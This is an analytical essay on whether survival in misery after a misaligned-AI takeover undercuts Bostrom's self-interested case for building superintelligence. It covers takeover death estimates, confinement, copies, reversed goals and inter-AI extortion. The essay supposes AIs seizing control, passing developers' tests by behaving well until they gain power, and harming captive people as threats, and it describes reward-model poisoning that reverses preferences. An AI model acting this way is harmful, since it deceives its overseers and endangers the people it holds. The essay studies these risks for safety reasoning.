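# Fates worse than death under misaligned AI, and how they change a self-interested person's view of the AI gamble

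## The choice between an AI gamble and an ordinary death

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would far outperform people at practically every kind of thinking. Nobody has built it yet. Many of those who expect it believe it could do several generations' worth of medical research in a few years, perhaps enough to halt ageing. Many also believe it could go wrong badly enough to kill everyone. The *AI gamble* is building superintelligence while both outcomes are possible, which means accepting a chance of catastrophe for a chance of a much longer and better life. The alternative is *ordinary mortality*, which means living and dying as people do now, without superintelligent AI.

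Some writers argue that a self-interested person should take the AI gamble even when the odds are poor. That person will die of ordinary causes within decades anyway, so a catastrophe would take away only those decades, while success could add centuries. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, remarked that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, and found this worrying. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The argument assumes that death is the worst thing that can happen to someone. If a person could survive a catastrophe in a state worse than death, the comparison must include that outcome, and it may no longer favor the gamble.

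A *misaligned AI* is an AI system whose goals differ from what its makers, or people in general, want. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. A takeover could kill everyone, leave people more or less alone, or keep some of them alive in bad conditions.

Continued life is *worse than death* when it is worse for the person living it than having no further life. The phrase is used here to rank possible futures, so that a person can judge which course of AI development they have reason to favour, with a vote, say, or a career. The comparison has no bearing on whether anyone should go on living. Anyone struggling with that question can talk to a doctor, a crisis line or a friend.

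### Bostrom's go/no-go model

A self-interested person counts only their own future. Death is set at zero, and all other outcomes are valued relative to it. The *expected value* of a course of action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Setting death at zero is a convention, but whether any outcome is worse than death, and so has a negative value, is a substantive question.

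The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting perspective, which is a little wider than self-interest because it counts the interests of everyone now alive, though it leaves out future generations that may never exist. But his simplest model follows the life expectancy of an average living person, so a self-interested reader can put their own numbers into it.

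The model offers two options, never launching superintelligence or launching it immediately. Without it, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 less a median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. About 0.07% of such people die in a year, and at that constant rate a life lasts on average 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. The launch also carries a probability x of "immediate universal death", after which nobody has any years left. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

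(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A more general version brings in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be weights for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

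According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the ceiling rises from 97.1% to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good as now, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the ceiling would be 33.3% if quality of life stayed the same, 66.7% if it doubled and 93.3% if it rose tenfold.

The 97% thus follows from the assumed figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom calls conservative. He notes that superintelligence might also reduce deaths from accidents and infections, and he leaves out mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where he also posted the paper, thought the figure arbitrary. He agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had picked it to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI risk is high.

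Other inputs matter as much. For example, the same formula gives a ceiling of 99.3% for someone with 10 years left and 95.7% for someone with 60. One LessWrong reader raised a worry about access to the new medicine. If a successful launch brought the long life to only one person in ten, and the rest lived out their 40 years, the ceiling would be about 77% for a person who didn't know which group they would be in. Medical progress without superintelligence would also lower the ceiling, to about 86% if it gave people 200 more years.

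Discounting makes the biggest difference. The simple model counts a year in the distant future the same as next year. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 by Bostrom's formula and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the ceiling falls to roughly 44%. This agrees with his own results. With the discount, equal quality of life and no progress in safety, he finds immediate launch better than never launching at a 20% risk of catastrophe and worse at 50%. So a person who cares much less about the far future has a far weaker case for the gamble, even without considering fates worse than death.

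Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Most of the paper is about how long to wait for safety work before launching. His closest approach to advice is the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then being ready to slow down before full deployment. When a LessWrong reader thought he was calling a 97% risk acceptable, he replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He also would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct all things considered, but sees it as one possible component of a more complicated view.

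### Russian roulette or surgery

Several critics of AI development, including Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is misplaced and instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising risk of death each day. The surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day itself, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health.

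Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette walks away unharmed, but a patient who refuses the operation dies of the disease. On this point, surgery is the better analogy for a self-interested person's choice about AI, because if AI development stopped, they would still eventually die of something else.

The surgery analogy fits less well in other respects. One reader objected in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a failed launch, unlike a failed operation, would also kill everyone else now alive and prevent all later generations. Another complained that the analysis left out the patient's preferences and gave the decision to a planner. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably still decides, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it.

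In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years. He regards Bostrom's restriction to people now alive as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the output of a calculation.

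These are serious objections to using the argument to guide governments. They are much weaker against a person who asks only about their own prospects, because such a person has by stipulation set aside their grandchildren and everyone else's consent. (Few people are really like that. The self-interested standpoint isolates one of the considerations that move them.) The doubt about preferences still applies in the self-interested case, since a person may not much want a thousand years of life.

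Bostrom's surgery analogy has another gap, which matters more here. His patient either recovers or dies, but real operations can have other results. Patients considering a bypass ask about strokes as well as death, and some dread surviving with severe damage more than dying. A surgeon who told them only the death rate would leave out something they need to decide.

### How death became the floor

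Three of Bostrom's choices keep everything in the model at or above zero.

He defines failure as immediate universal death. Failure therefore contributes x times zero years to the sum, leaving only the probability of success times the value of success. The risk of catastrophe can reduce this total towards zero but not below it.

He also makes the quality weights positive, so every extra year of life adds some value, however little. Someone who survives a catastrophe in terrible conditions is therefore better off than someone who died in it. This explains a remark near the end of the paper that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher because it might not kill everyone. If the weights could be negative, survival might be the worst outcome of the gamble.

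Finally, he limits the paper to "mundane" considerations, which most educated people today would not find outlandish once they accepted the assumed technology. He sets aside "arcane" ones, including anthropics (reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer), simulation theory, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology, unusual decision theories, digital minds with moral status and infinite ethics. He considers these relevant and important, but fears that they would obscure simpler points.

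The refinements in the rest of the paper still treat death as the worst outcome. For instance, Bostrom allows that extra years may matter less to people the more they already have. He observes that few would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. (Health economists use similar questions in the *standard gamble*, which measures how good or bad a state is by the risks a person would accept to gain or avoid it.) Such caution lowers the value of the 1,400 years relative to the 40, but both remain better than death.

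### The missing fourth outcome

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the commenter cousin_it objected that the argument compares three outcomes: people live normal lives and die, AI gives everyone longevity, or AI kills everyone. It omits a fourth, in which AI makes things much worse than killing everyone, for example by leaving large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Another reader made the same objection to Bostrom: "You assume early death is the worst possibility."

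Cousin_it thought such outcomes typical of many *near misses*, attempts at alignment that get much right but fail in a way that leaves people alive and badly off. The case that worried cousin_it most was one in which powerful people align the AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else permanently. That AI works as its owners intended, but it still belongs in the comparison because its obedience to them doesn't make the people they rule any better off. The logical point requires only that such an outcome has a probability above zero and is worse than death. How likely it is, and why an AI or its owner would want it, are separate questions.

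One commenter in the discussion defended Bostrom's omission of fates worse than death, and thought he had deliberately set them aside as arcane to consider only lives saved and lost. The same commenter thought the right framing could make such fates seem quite ordinary, for example the possibility that one's political enemies win forever. Another commenter was blunter: "Fates worse than death are hardly arcane. They occur every day." This commenter added that the medical powers Bostrom expects from superintelligence already imply the power to inflict far worse fates than are possible now.

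Bostrom's restriction to mundane matters seems to excuse him from discussing some fates worse than death but not others. Scenarios in which an AI runs copies of people's minds, or harms people as a threat in bargaining with another superintelligence, do involve topics on his list of arcane ones. But a regime could use machine guards to imprison and torture people without involving any of those topics. Imprisonment and torture are familiar, and a reader who has already accepted the premise of centuries of rejuvenated life can hardly find them outlandish by comparison.

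The point about medicine deserves more than the one sentence it gets in the discussion. Death now limits how long anyone can suffer. Technology that keeps a body healthy for 1,400 years could remove that limit for someone whom other people or an AI chose to keep alive. The long life that makes the good outcome so good would then make the terrible one correspondingly bad. The *severity ratio*, k, is how far the terrible outcome lies below death divided by how far the good outcome lies above it. If quality weights could be negative, 1,400 years at −1 would be as far below death as 1,400 years at +1 is above it, and k would be 1. A shorter or milder ordeal would give a smaller k, and a more intense one would give a larger k.

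If such fates occur every day, as the writer claims, then ordinary mortality also carries some risk of them, through illness or at the hands of other people. The writer does not draw this conclusion, or consider that an aligned superintelligence might remove part of that risk. Adding the fourth outcome only to the gamble would repeat the original mistake in the other direction. A fair comparison includes it on both sides and depends on how much the gamble raises or lowers the risk.

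### One person's fate and suffering on a large scale

Some participants in the discussion called the missing outcome an *s-risk*. The term, short for suffering risk, means a risk that the total amount of suffering will be vastly larger than any so far, whoever the sufferers are. They might be animals, or digital minds that do not exist yet. A self-interested person is concerned with whether they themselves will suffer, which could happen without an s-risk and might not happen in one.

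An estimate of how likely an s-risk is can't be used directly as an estimate of how likely one living person is to suffer a terrible fate, because that person would first have to survive the catastrophe and then be among those kept in misery. If a misaligned AI killed every human quickly and then created an enormous number of suffering digital minds, this would be an s-risk of the gravest kind, but a self-interested person would count it as zero, the same as any other death. If a ruler with a perfectly obedient AI instead kept a thousand opponents alive in misery for centuries, the total suffering might be modest compared with all the suffering in the world today, but for each of the thousand it would be far worse than dying.

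## Why an indifferent AI might leave people alive, and in what condition

People can suffer a terrible fate after an AI takeover only if they survive it, and some researchers think almost nobody would. They expect a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than hostile, and to kill them in the course of using the Earth for other things.

Other researchers expect many people to survive. They mostly accept that an AI with no concern for people, and no outside reason to spare them, would kill everyone, but they doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent.

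### The case that everyone dies

Nate Soares (2023) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would burn living things for their energy. He recalled, from a calculation he had not checked in years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to think faster or launch space probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise drift out of range as the universe expands.

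Soares argues that an AI would not leave the Earth alone just because there is far more energy elsewhere. It could mine asteroids and harvest the living world too, and it would do so as long as the harvest yielded more energy than it used. It might also surround the sun with collectors, which would make everything on Earth freeze even if the AI never touched the planet.

Another reason Soares gives, unrelated to energy, is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to keep all of them under surveillance indefinitely while they tried to evade it.

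Soares doesn't take the survival of cows and horses as evidence that an indifferent AI would spare people. He thinks cows survive because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell sharply once there were cars, and the rest survive because some people like horses. People would likewise be safe with an AI that preferred having them around to using their matter for something else. Soares doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI. He thinks that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

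Soares gives no percentage for deaths after a takeover, but in the comments under his post he wrote that he saw no plausible future for humanity that avoids something he would count squarely as death. He was less sure what might come afterwards. For example, the AI might save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, or humanity might get a small future on a computer made from a spare asteroid. Soares considers these outcomes closer to afterlives than to survival, but a self-interested person may still have to experience them.

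### How little it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that the chance of a takeover killing billions was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. He thought most of that gain would be time saved, because industry growing at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and holding back enough to keep the Earth livable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He considered the energy in living things negligible compared with that delay.

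He took a similar view of the danger of humanity as a rival. Killing people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. But he argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by devoting less than a trillionth of its resources to security.

If sparing people takes so few resources, a very weak preference could be enough for an AI to do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people readily spend more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilization that created it. He thought the chance that it would care a little could be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. The preference could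 also be against people, since an AI might dislike them.

Even an AI with no such preference might spare people if it got something in return. Aliens who cared about humanity might offer it a trade. Christiano also suggested that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Soares found arguments of this sort relatively implausible.

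Christiano still expected a large risk of mass death, mostly for reasons other than indifference. If several AIs were fighting, a lead of a few days might decide the winner, so any AI that held back for people's sake could lose. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down. Other AIs might be impatient, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data center.

### Estimates of how many would die

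Ryan Greenblatt estimates the parts of this argument numerically in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He calls the piece "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the expected death toll would be about 50% of the people now alive, with a 25% chance of human extinction.

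He starts with deaths from industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either their own or one that comes from a trade with someone else. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%, since the AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, be locked in a race with one another, or never get around to something that mattered so little to them. That leaves a chance of about 70% that a small motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, including one for the possibility of a much stronger motive, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15% and the expected share of people it kills at about 30%.

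The takeover itself could also kill people. If industry does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs actively want people dead. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction, and in the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly 50%.

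A commenter under Soares's post had earlier estimated a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and about a one-in-three chance that it kills everyone. The commenter later became more hopeful and lowered the first estimate to 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half of people die.

These estimates depend heavily on what it means for an AI to care slightly. In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a living Earth to a dead one but always give up the Earth for one more galaxy because it values the galaxy more, so on this view a small preference normally has no effect.

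Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant something stronger, a willingness to give up around a billionth of one's resources when the choice actually comes. He thinks people show this kind of restraint, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would show no such restraint. The reader still thought human restraint was a poor model of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A reader of the Redwood Research version put the chance that an AI would care even a little, counting trade as a reason, at no more than 10–15%.

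Nobody can test any of this on a superintelligence, and Greenblatt's estimate would change a lot if his 85% became 15%. But even a person who accepts the sceptical reader's pessimistic 10–15% can't rule out life after a takeover when comparing the AI gamble with ordinary mortality.

Greenblatt's 50% also can't be used here as a count of deaths. His definition of "death" includes the unwanted uploading of a person's mind, as well as some outcomes in which a person goes on living, such as an unwanted change to their mind that they would consider as bad as death or worse. He notes separately that survivors could end up in other conditions as bad as death or worse. His broad definition makes sense for his purposes, but a self-interested person needs to separate outcomes worth zero from those worth less than zero.

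### What a slight concern would buy

The argument that keeping people alive would take few resources supports survival better than it supports a good life. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth as it is would take more resources than keeping people's bodies alive, and that keeping only uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. So an AI that cared very weakly about people might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter.

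Comfort inside the shelter would also take few resources, however. If the whole Earth takes less than a billionth of what the AI has, decent food and company for a few billion people can't take much more. An AI that cared even slightly how people's lives went would probably provide them. Bad conditions are more likely if the AI cares about something else, such as the number of living humans or the survival of the species. Such an AI could fully meet its goal while everyone it kept was miserable.

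An indifferent AI also has no particular reason to make people suffer, unlike an AI or an owner that uses cruelty deliberately. If people were miserable under it, that would be because it neglected them or pursued a goal without regard for how they felt.

### A remnant, a shelter and a zoo

A takeover might kill most people and leave scattered groups in the ruins of the economy. They would survive only because the AI had no need to kill them, or no need yet. They would live until the AI's industry, hunger, illness or old age killed them, so most would live this way for no longer than an ordinary lifetime, and often for much less.

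Such a life could be very hard, and some of it might be worse than death. But many people have wanted to go on living through famines and wars. Nobody would be prolonging these lives, so the worst of them would also be short compared with the centuries considered elsewhere in this comparison. A typical survivor in the ruins would probably be worse off than someone who lives and dies in the ordinary way, but not much worse off than if they had died.

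Confinement could last much longer. Soares offers his point about rivals as a reason to kill people, but it becomes a reason to imprison them if the AI slightly prefers to keep them alive. One commenter under his post thought guarding them would be easy, because several superintelligent AI police for each person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. The police could also staff a human "retirement home", the commenter suggested.

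How long people were confined would depend on what the AI was trying to preserve. If it wanted only to avoid killing anyone, it might let people grow old and die. If it wanted a certain number of humans to exist, it would have a reason to use the same life-extending medicine that makes the good outcome of the AI gamble so attractive, and perhaps no reason to let anyone refuse it. For most people, comfortable confinement with the option to die would still be much better than death. Confinement in a bare shelter might not be, especially if the occupants could neither leave nor decline treatment for hundreds of years.

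An AI might also keep people because it found them interesting. It could study them as specimens, save them for trade with aliens who wanted a human zoo, or enjoy them as people enjoy horses. Someone who keeps a pet out of fondness usually wants it to be well, though they may be wrong about what that requires, while a collector may want only a typical example in good physical condition.

The AI would keep such people for as long as it remained interested or expected a buyer. That might be a very long time if living humans were hard to replace, but Soares's argument suggests that an AI able to build something more interesting out of the same matter would eventually do so. The AI might also need only a few thousand specimens for science or trade, in which case almost everyone else would be dead. Whether the survivors would be better off dead would depend on how the AI treated them. Many versions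 of the zoo would be dull and humiliating but better than death, while a specimen that an AI repeatedly used in harmful experiments could be much worse off.

### Altered people and copies

An AI might care about something close to people without caring about people as they are. Soares compares this to how humans might preserve nature but remove the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste, and end up protecting something quite different from what was there before. An AI that treated humanity this way might keep what Soares calls a facsimile. The original people would be dead if the AI built the facsimile from scratch, but they would survive in a sense if it made the facsimile by altering them.

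Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to strongly approve of it. These people could live for as long as the AI wanted approval, and they might not want to end their condition even if they could. If they were really content, the change might be no worse than death for them, though Greenblatt would count it as death if it made them extremely different people. It would be worse if the AI changed only what it could measure. The sceptical reader of the Redwood Research version expected an AI with garbled goals about humans to run low-fidelity humans that said "amazing work" all day. An AI could likewise make living people praise it without making them happy, which would remove the most obvious sign that anything was wrong.

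Keeping a record of a person's brain would take fewer resources than any other form of survival. An AI might record everyone's brain before destroying the Earth, either because it cared slightly about people or because an alien might someday buy the records. There is no reason to think a stored record feels anything. But if someone ran it as a copy of the person, and if minds on computers can be conscious, the copy could live as long as the hardware lasted. It would not age, and whoever controlled the computer could restart it after it stopped. It might have no way to end its own life. Copies could therefore have some of the best lives after a takeover and some of the worst, depending on who ran them and why.

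Whether a self-interested person should fear for a copy of themselves depends on what makes a future person the same person. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams described what seems to be one kind of case in two ways. In the first, a machine swaps two people's memories and characters, and each must decide beforehand which body will later receive money and which will be tortured. It seems sensible to want the money to go to the body that will have one's own memories, as if a person goes where their mind goes. In the second, a captor tells someone that he will torture him tomorrow, after replacing his memories with someone else's. The victim would surely still be afraid, as if a person stays with their body. A copy on a computer has the person's mind but not their body, so they should fear for it on the first view but not on the second. But on the second view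 they should fear any suffering in their own body, however much the AI has changed them. Williams leaned towards the second view but found the conflict puzzling. Someone who is unsure can't simply ignore what happens to the copy, and might reasonably give its suffering part of the weight they would give their own.

### Bostrom's 100%

Bostrom cites both Christiano and Greenblatt near the end of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His 97% ceiling is for the probability that AI causes human extinction. For misaligned superintelligence, which some people might survive, he says the tolerable probability is "plausibly as high as 100% with the given assumptions".

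In a footnote he lets x in his formula stand for the expected share of people who die. If half of them would die in a takeover, as Greenblatt guesses, then even if a takeover is certain, x is only 50%, well below 97%. But the formula then assigns every survivor, including those in the shelter and the zoo, the 1,400 years of healthy life that an aligned superintelligence would have given them.

The calculation needs a separate value for survivors. Let M be the probability that launching superintelligence leads to a takeover, and d the share of people who would die in one. Let S be the average value of a survivor's remaining life, measured in years as good as life is now. Launching is then better than never launching if

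(1 − M) × 1,400 + M × (1 − d) × S > 40

If a takeover is certain, M is 1, the first term disappears, and the condition becomes (1 − d) × S > 40. No negative value of S can satisfy this, so Bostrom's 100% requires lives after a takeover to be worth living. With Greenblatt's 50% for d, S would have to be more than 80, or twice the 40 years that people can expect anyway.

The table gives the highest tolerable probability of a takeover for several values of S, as an illustration, with d at 50%.

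| Average value of a survivor's remaining life | Ceiling on M |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years as good as now | 100% |
| 40 years as good as now | 98.6% |
| Zero, no better than death | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years as far below death as life now is above it | 64.8% |

The second row is roughly the case where the AI lets people live out a normal lifespan and gives them nothing more, which the commenter under Soares's post counted as survival. In the last row, every survivor is miserable, which few people expect from an indifferent AI.

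Bostrom's remark is consistent with his model, since the assumptions he means include positive quality weights. But Christiano and Greenblatt, whose views support the remark, expect survivors partly because of aliens, simulations and trade between powerful AIs, all of which Bostrom excluded from his paper as arcane. If those possibilities can count in favor of survival, the possibility of waking up as someone else's copy should count too.

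S is also an average, so the remark could be wrong even if most survivors were content. Suppose nine in ten survivors had 200 years as good as life is now, and the other one had 1,400 years that were as much worse than death as life now is better than death. The average would be 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,400, which is 40. Only half of people would survive, so a certain takeover would be worth 20 years to a person who didn't know which group they would be in, compared with 40 for ordinary mortality.

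## Why an AI or its owner might keep people in suffering

An indifferent AI might leave survivors in misery through neglect, but it would have little reason to prolong their misery. Prolonged suffering is more likely if whoever holds power has a reason to keep people alive and either a reason to make them suffer or a mistaken idea of what is good for them.

Researchers on suffering risks have been looking for such reasons for about a decade. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor complained that discussions of humanity's future usually consider only extinction and utopia. They argued that even if each route to enormous suffering is unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor argued that suffering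 risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

Many of those who might suffer don't exist yet, such as worker robots that can feel pain or people in an AI's simulations of Earth's past, so a self-interested person can leave them out when weighing the AI gamble.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* includes Tobias Baumann's classification, which helps identify the s-risks that could involve people now alive. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing a large goal, and could include harm from an AI that misjudges what people need. Agential s-risks come from intelligent beings who cause harm intentionally, whether to pressure a rival or out of cruelty. Natural s-risks arise without anyone's involvement and matter little here. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) instead divides bad AI outcomes into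 controlled AI gone bad, near misses and uncontrolled AI. In the first category, an AI can do what its owners want and still ruin other people's lives.

### An AI that gets people slightly wrong

Suppose developers manage to give an AI some concern for human life, but its idea of a good life differs from theirs, and it becomes too powerful for anyone to correct. It would then put as much effort into pursuing its mistaken idea as an aligned AI would have put into making people happy.

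If people asked such an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, for example, it might create minds with severe depression or anxiety. An AI could fail people already alive in a similar way if it treated normal brain scan readings as happiness, or valued survival so highly that it never let a patient refuse treatment. Such an AI might understand perfectly well what people had meant, but it wouldn't care.

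Well-meaning humans sometimes cause this kind of harm too. Some Buddhists buy caged birds to set them free, and hunters trap more birds because they can sell them to these buyers.

If nobody tried to align AI with human values, the risk of a near miss in AI alignment would be close to zero, because the AI's goals would have nothing to do with people. The risk would also be zero if alignment succeeded completely. It peaks somewhere in between, which makes it harder to decide how long to wait before launching an AI.

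Near misses might not be very bad, because the suffering would be a by-product. The AI would not be trying to cause pain, so it would usually cause much less than it could. An AI close enough to human values to keep people alive may also have learned that people want to avoid agony almost above everything else. It would then prevent the worst suffering even while getting much else wrong. Near misses should also be rare if Soares is right that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

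The last point is weaker for AI trained on human writing and human ratings, as developers train it now. Such an AI could easily end up with values that are human in some respects and alien in others. But most slight errors about what is good for people would probably leave them bored, coddled or constrained rather than in a condition worse than death. The dangerous cases are those in which the AI both misjudges suffering and prevents anyone from leaving or dying.

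### An AI with its goal reversed

The worst near miss is a complete reversal of the AI's goal. Suppose developers wrote a function V that scores how good every possible outcome is, and told an AI to maximize it. If the AI minimized V instead, it would use the same knowledge of human values to seek the worst outcome. The more accurately V described those values, the closer the AI could come to the outcome people dread most.

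In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a risk "hyperexistential" if the outcome would be worse than everyone's quick death. He argues that developers should keep their designs far from any that could lead to such an outcome. An AI that contains V doesn't meet this standard, because a single error could turn V into −V.

Yudkowsky considers having developers add a decoy to the AI's goal: an intense dislike of something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the goal were then reversed by accident, the AI would fill the universe with these papers and would have no special interest in hurting anyone. He thinks this decoy would fail because an intelligent AI would realize that the papers were a danger only because its own goal mentioned them, so it would leave the dislike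 out of any successor it built. A better decoy might be an event that people don't care about and that would happen now and then anyway.

His preferred remedy is to leave out the dangerous information. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting the world in ways its operators hadn't approved. It would never have a full description of human values, and in particular it would treat death and everything worse than death as equally bad. Reversing its goal could still lead to a catastrophe, but wouldn't make it pursue anything worse than death.

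One reader of the Arbital article pointed out that an AI that doesn't distinguish between death and worse fates would have no reason to prefer death when the only choices were death and something worse. It would not help a severely ill person who begged to die, so the remedy for a reversed goal could produce the more ordinary near miss in which a patient can't refuse treatment. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid, since to value something is to prefer it to something else. This objection looks stronger now that developers build AI from language models, which learn a great deal from human writing about what people fear.

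Yudkowsky also argues that an AI would have to want or identify very particular outcomes to cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, whereas most simple goals would lead it only to kill everyone. He therefore hopes that developers can stay well away from such catastrophes.

A small reversal has actually happened. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained a language model with rewards based on human ratings and a penalty for straying too far from natural language. While reorganizing their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English. Because raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that, however innocent the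 prompt. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

Such a crude fault seems unlikely to survive in a far more capable system. If developers accidentally rewarded an AI for failing at everything, it would be bad at everything, and they would notice long before it could threaten anyone. A dangerous fault would have to reverse the AI's concern for people while leaving its abilities intact. The AI would also have to pass its developers' tests, perhaps by recognizing the tests and behaving well until it had power. A hardware error could reverse the goal after testing, but error-correcting memory already guards against such errors, and separate teams could each write a version of the goal for comparison.

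The nearest thing today's AI systems have to a formula for human values with a plus sign in front is a reward model, a separate model that scores an AI's answers during training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, each labeled to favor the harmful answer. The model's preferences also reversed in seven other subjects. The reversal was more complete than when the researchers trained the underlying language model on the same data. They traced the reversal to two changes. Any narrow training of this kind brought the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, and harmful data then moved the harmful ones to the side that receives high scores.

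A modest amount of bad data can therefore have an effect similar to that of the 2019 sign error. But the researchers produced this reversal deliberately, and a developer could detect one like it by having the reward model score a few ordinary answers. Preferring the worse of two answers is also very different from searching for the worst thing that could happen to people. A superintelligence seems much less likely to have a lasting reversal than to be wrong about people in some respects, though a reversal would be much worse for anyone the AI kept alive.

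### Threats between powerful agents

An AI with no interest in suffering for its own sake might still cause suffering to put pressure on someone else. Suppose two AIs control different parts of the world, and only one of them cares about people. The other could threaten to harm the people within its reach unless its rival gave up some territory. Althaus and Gloor mention such extortion as one way conflict between a compassionate side and an uncompassionate one could cause great suffering. Yudkowsky makes the similar point that if an AI shares human values and can be swayed by extortion, the most effective threat against it is the outcome it ranks lowest.

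If the threat works, the people are unharmed. If it fails, carrying it out would take the AI some effort and gain it nothing in the present dispute. The AI might do so anyway to make others believe its next threat. It might also have bound itself in advance, because a rival can safely ignore a threat that the AI is free to drop. Humans find it hard to bind themselves convincingly. An AI might do it by letting its rival inspect its code, which would make both its threats and its promises more believable.

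Simple arithmetic shows when such a policy would pay. Let G be what the threatening AI gains if its rival gives in, c what it costs to carry out the threat, and p the probability that the rival gives in. An AI that always carries out failed threats gains on average if

p × G > (1 − p) × c

For example, if c is a hundredth of G, an AI gains on average from making threats whenever p is above about 1%. It could then have reason to make threats even if nearly all of them failed, and people would suffer each time one did.

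The inequality is also the best reason to think threats would be rare. Against a rival that never gives in, p is zero, so the threatener can only lose by making threats. A superintelligence that understood this would try to become known for ignoring threats. Two superintelligences should also be good at finding a settlement that both prefer to a damaging fight.

But a policy of ignoring threats protects people only if the other side knows about it in time and believes it. If one AI bound itself to carry out its threat just as the other bound itself never to give in, people would suffer even though neither AI wanted that outcome. Settlements can also fail when both sides are well informed. An AI that expects its rival to become stronger may prefer to fight now, because it can't be sure the rival will keep an agreement later.

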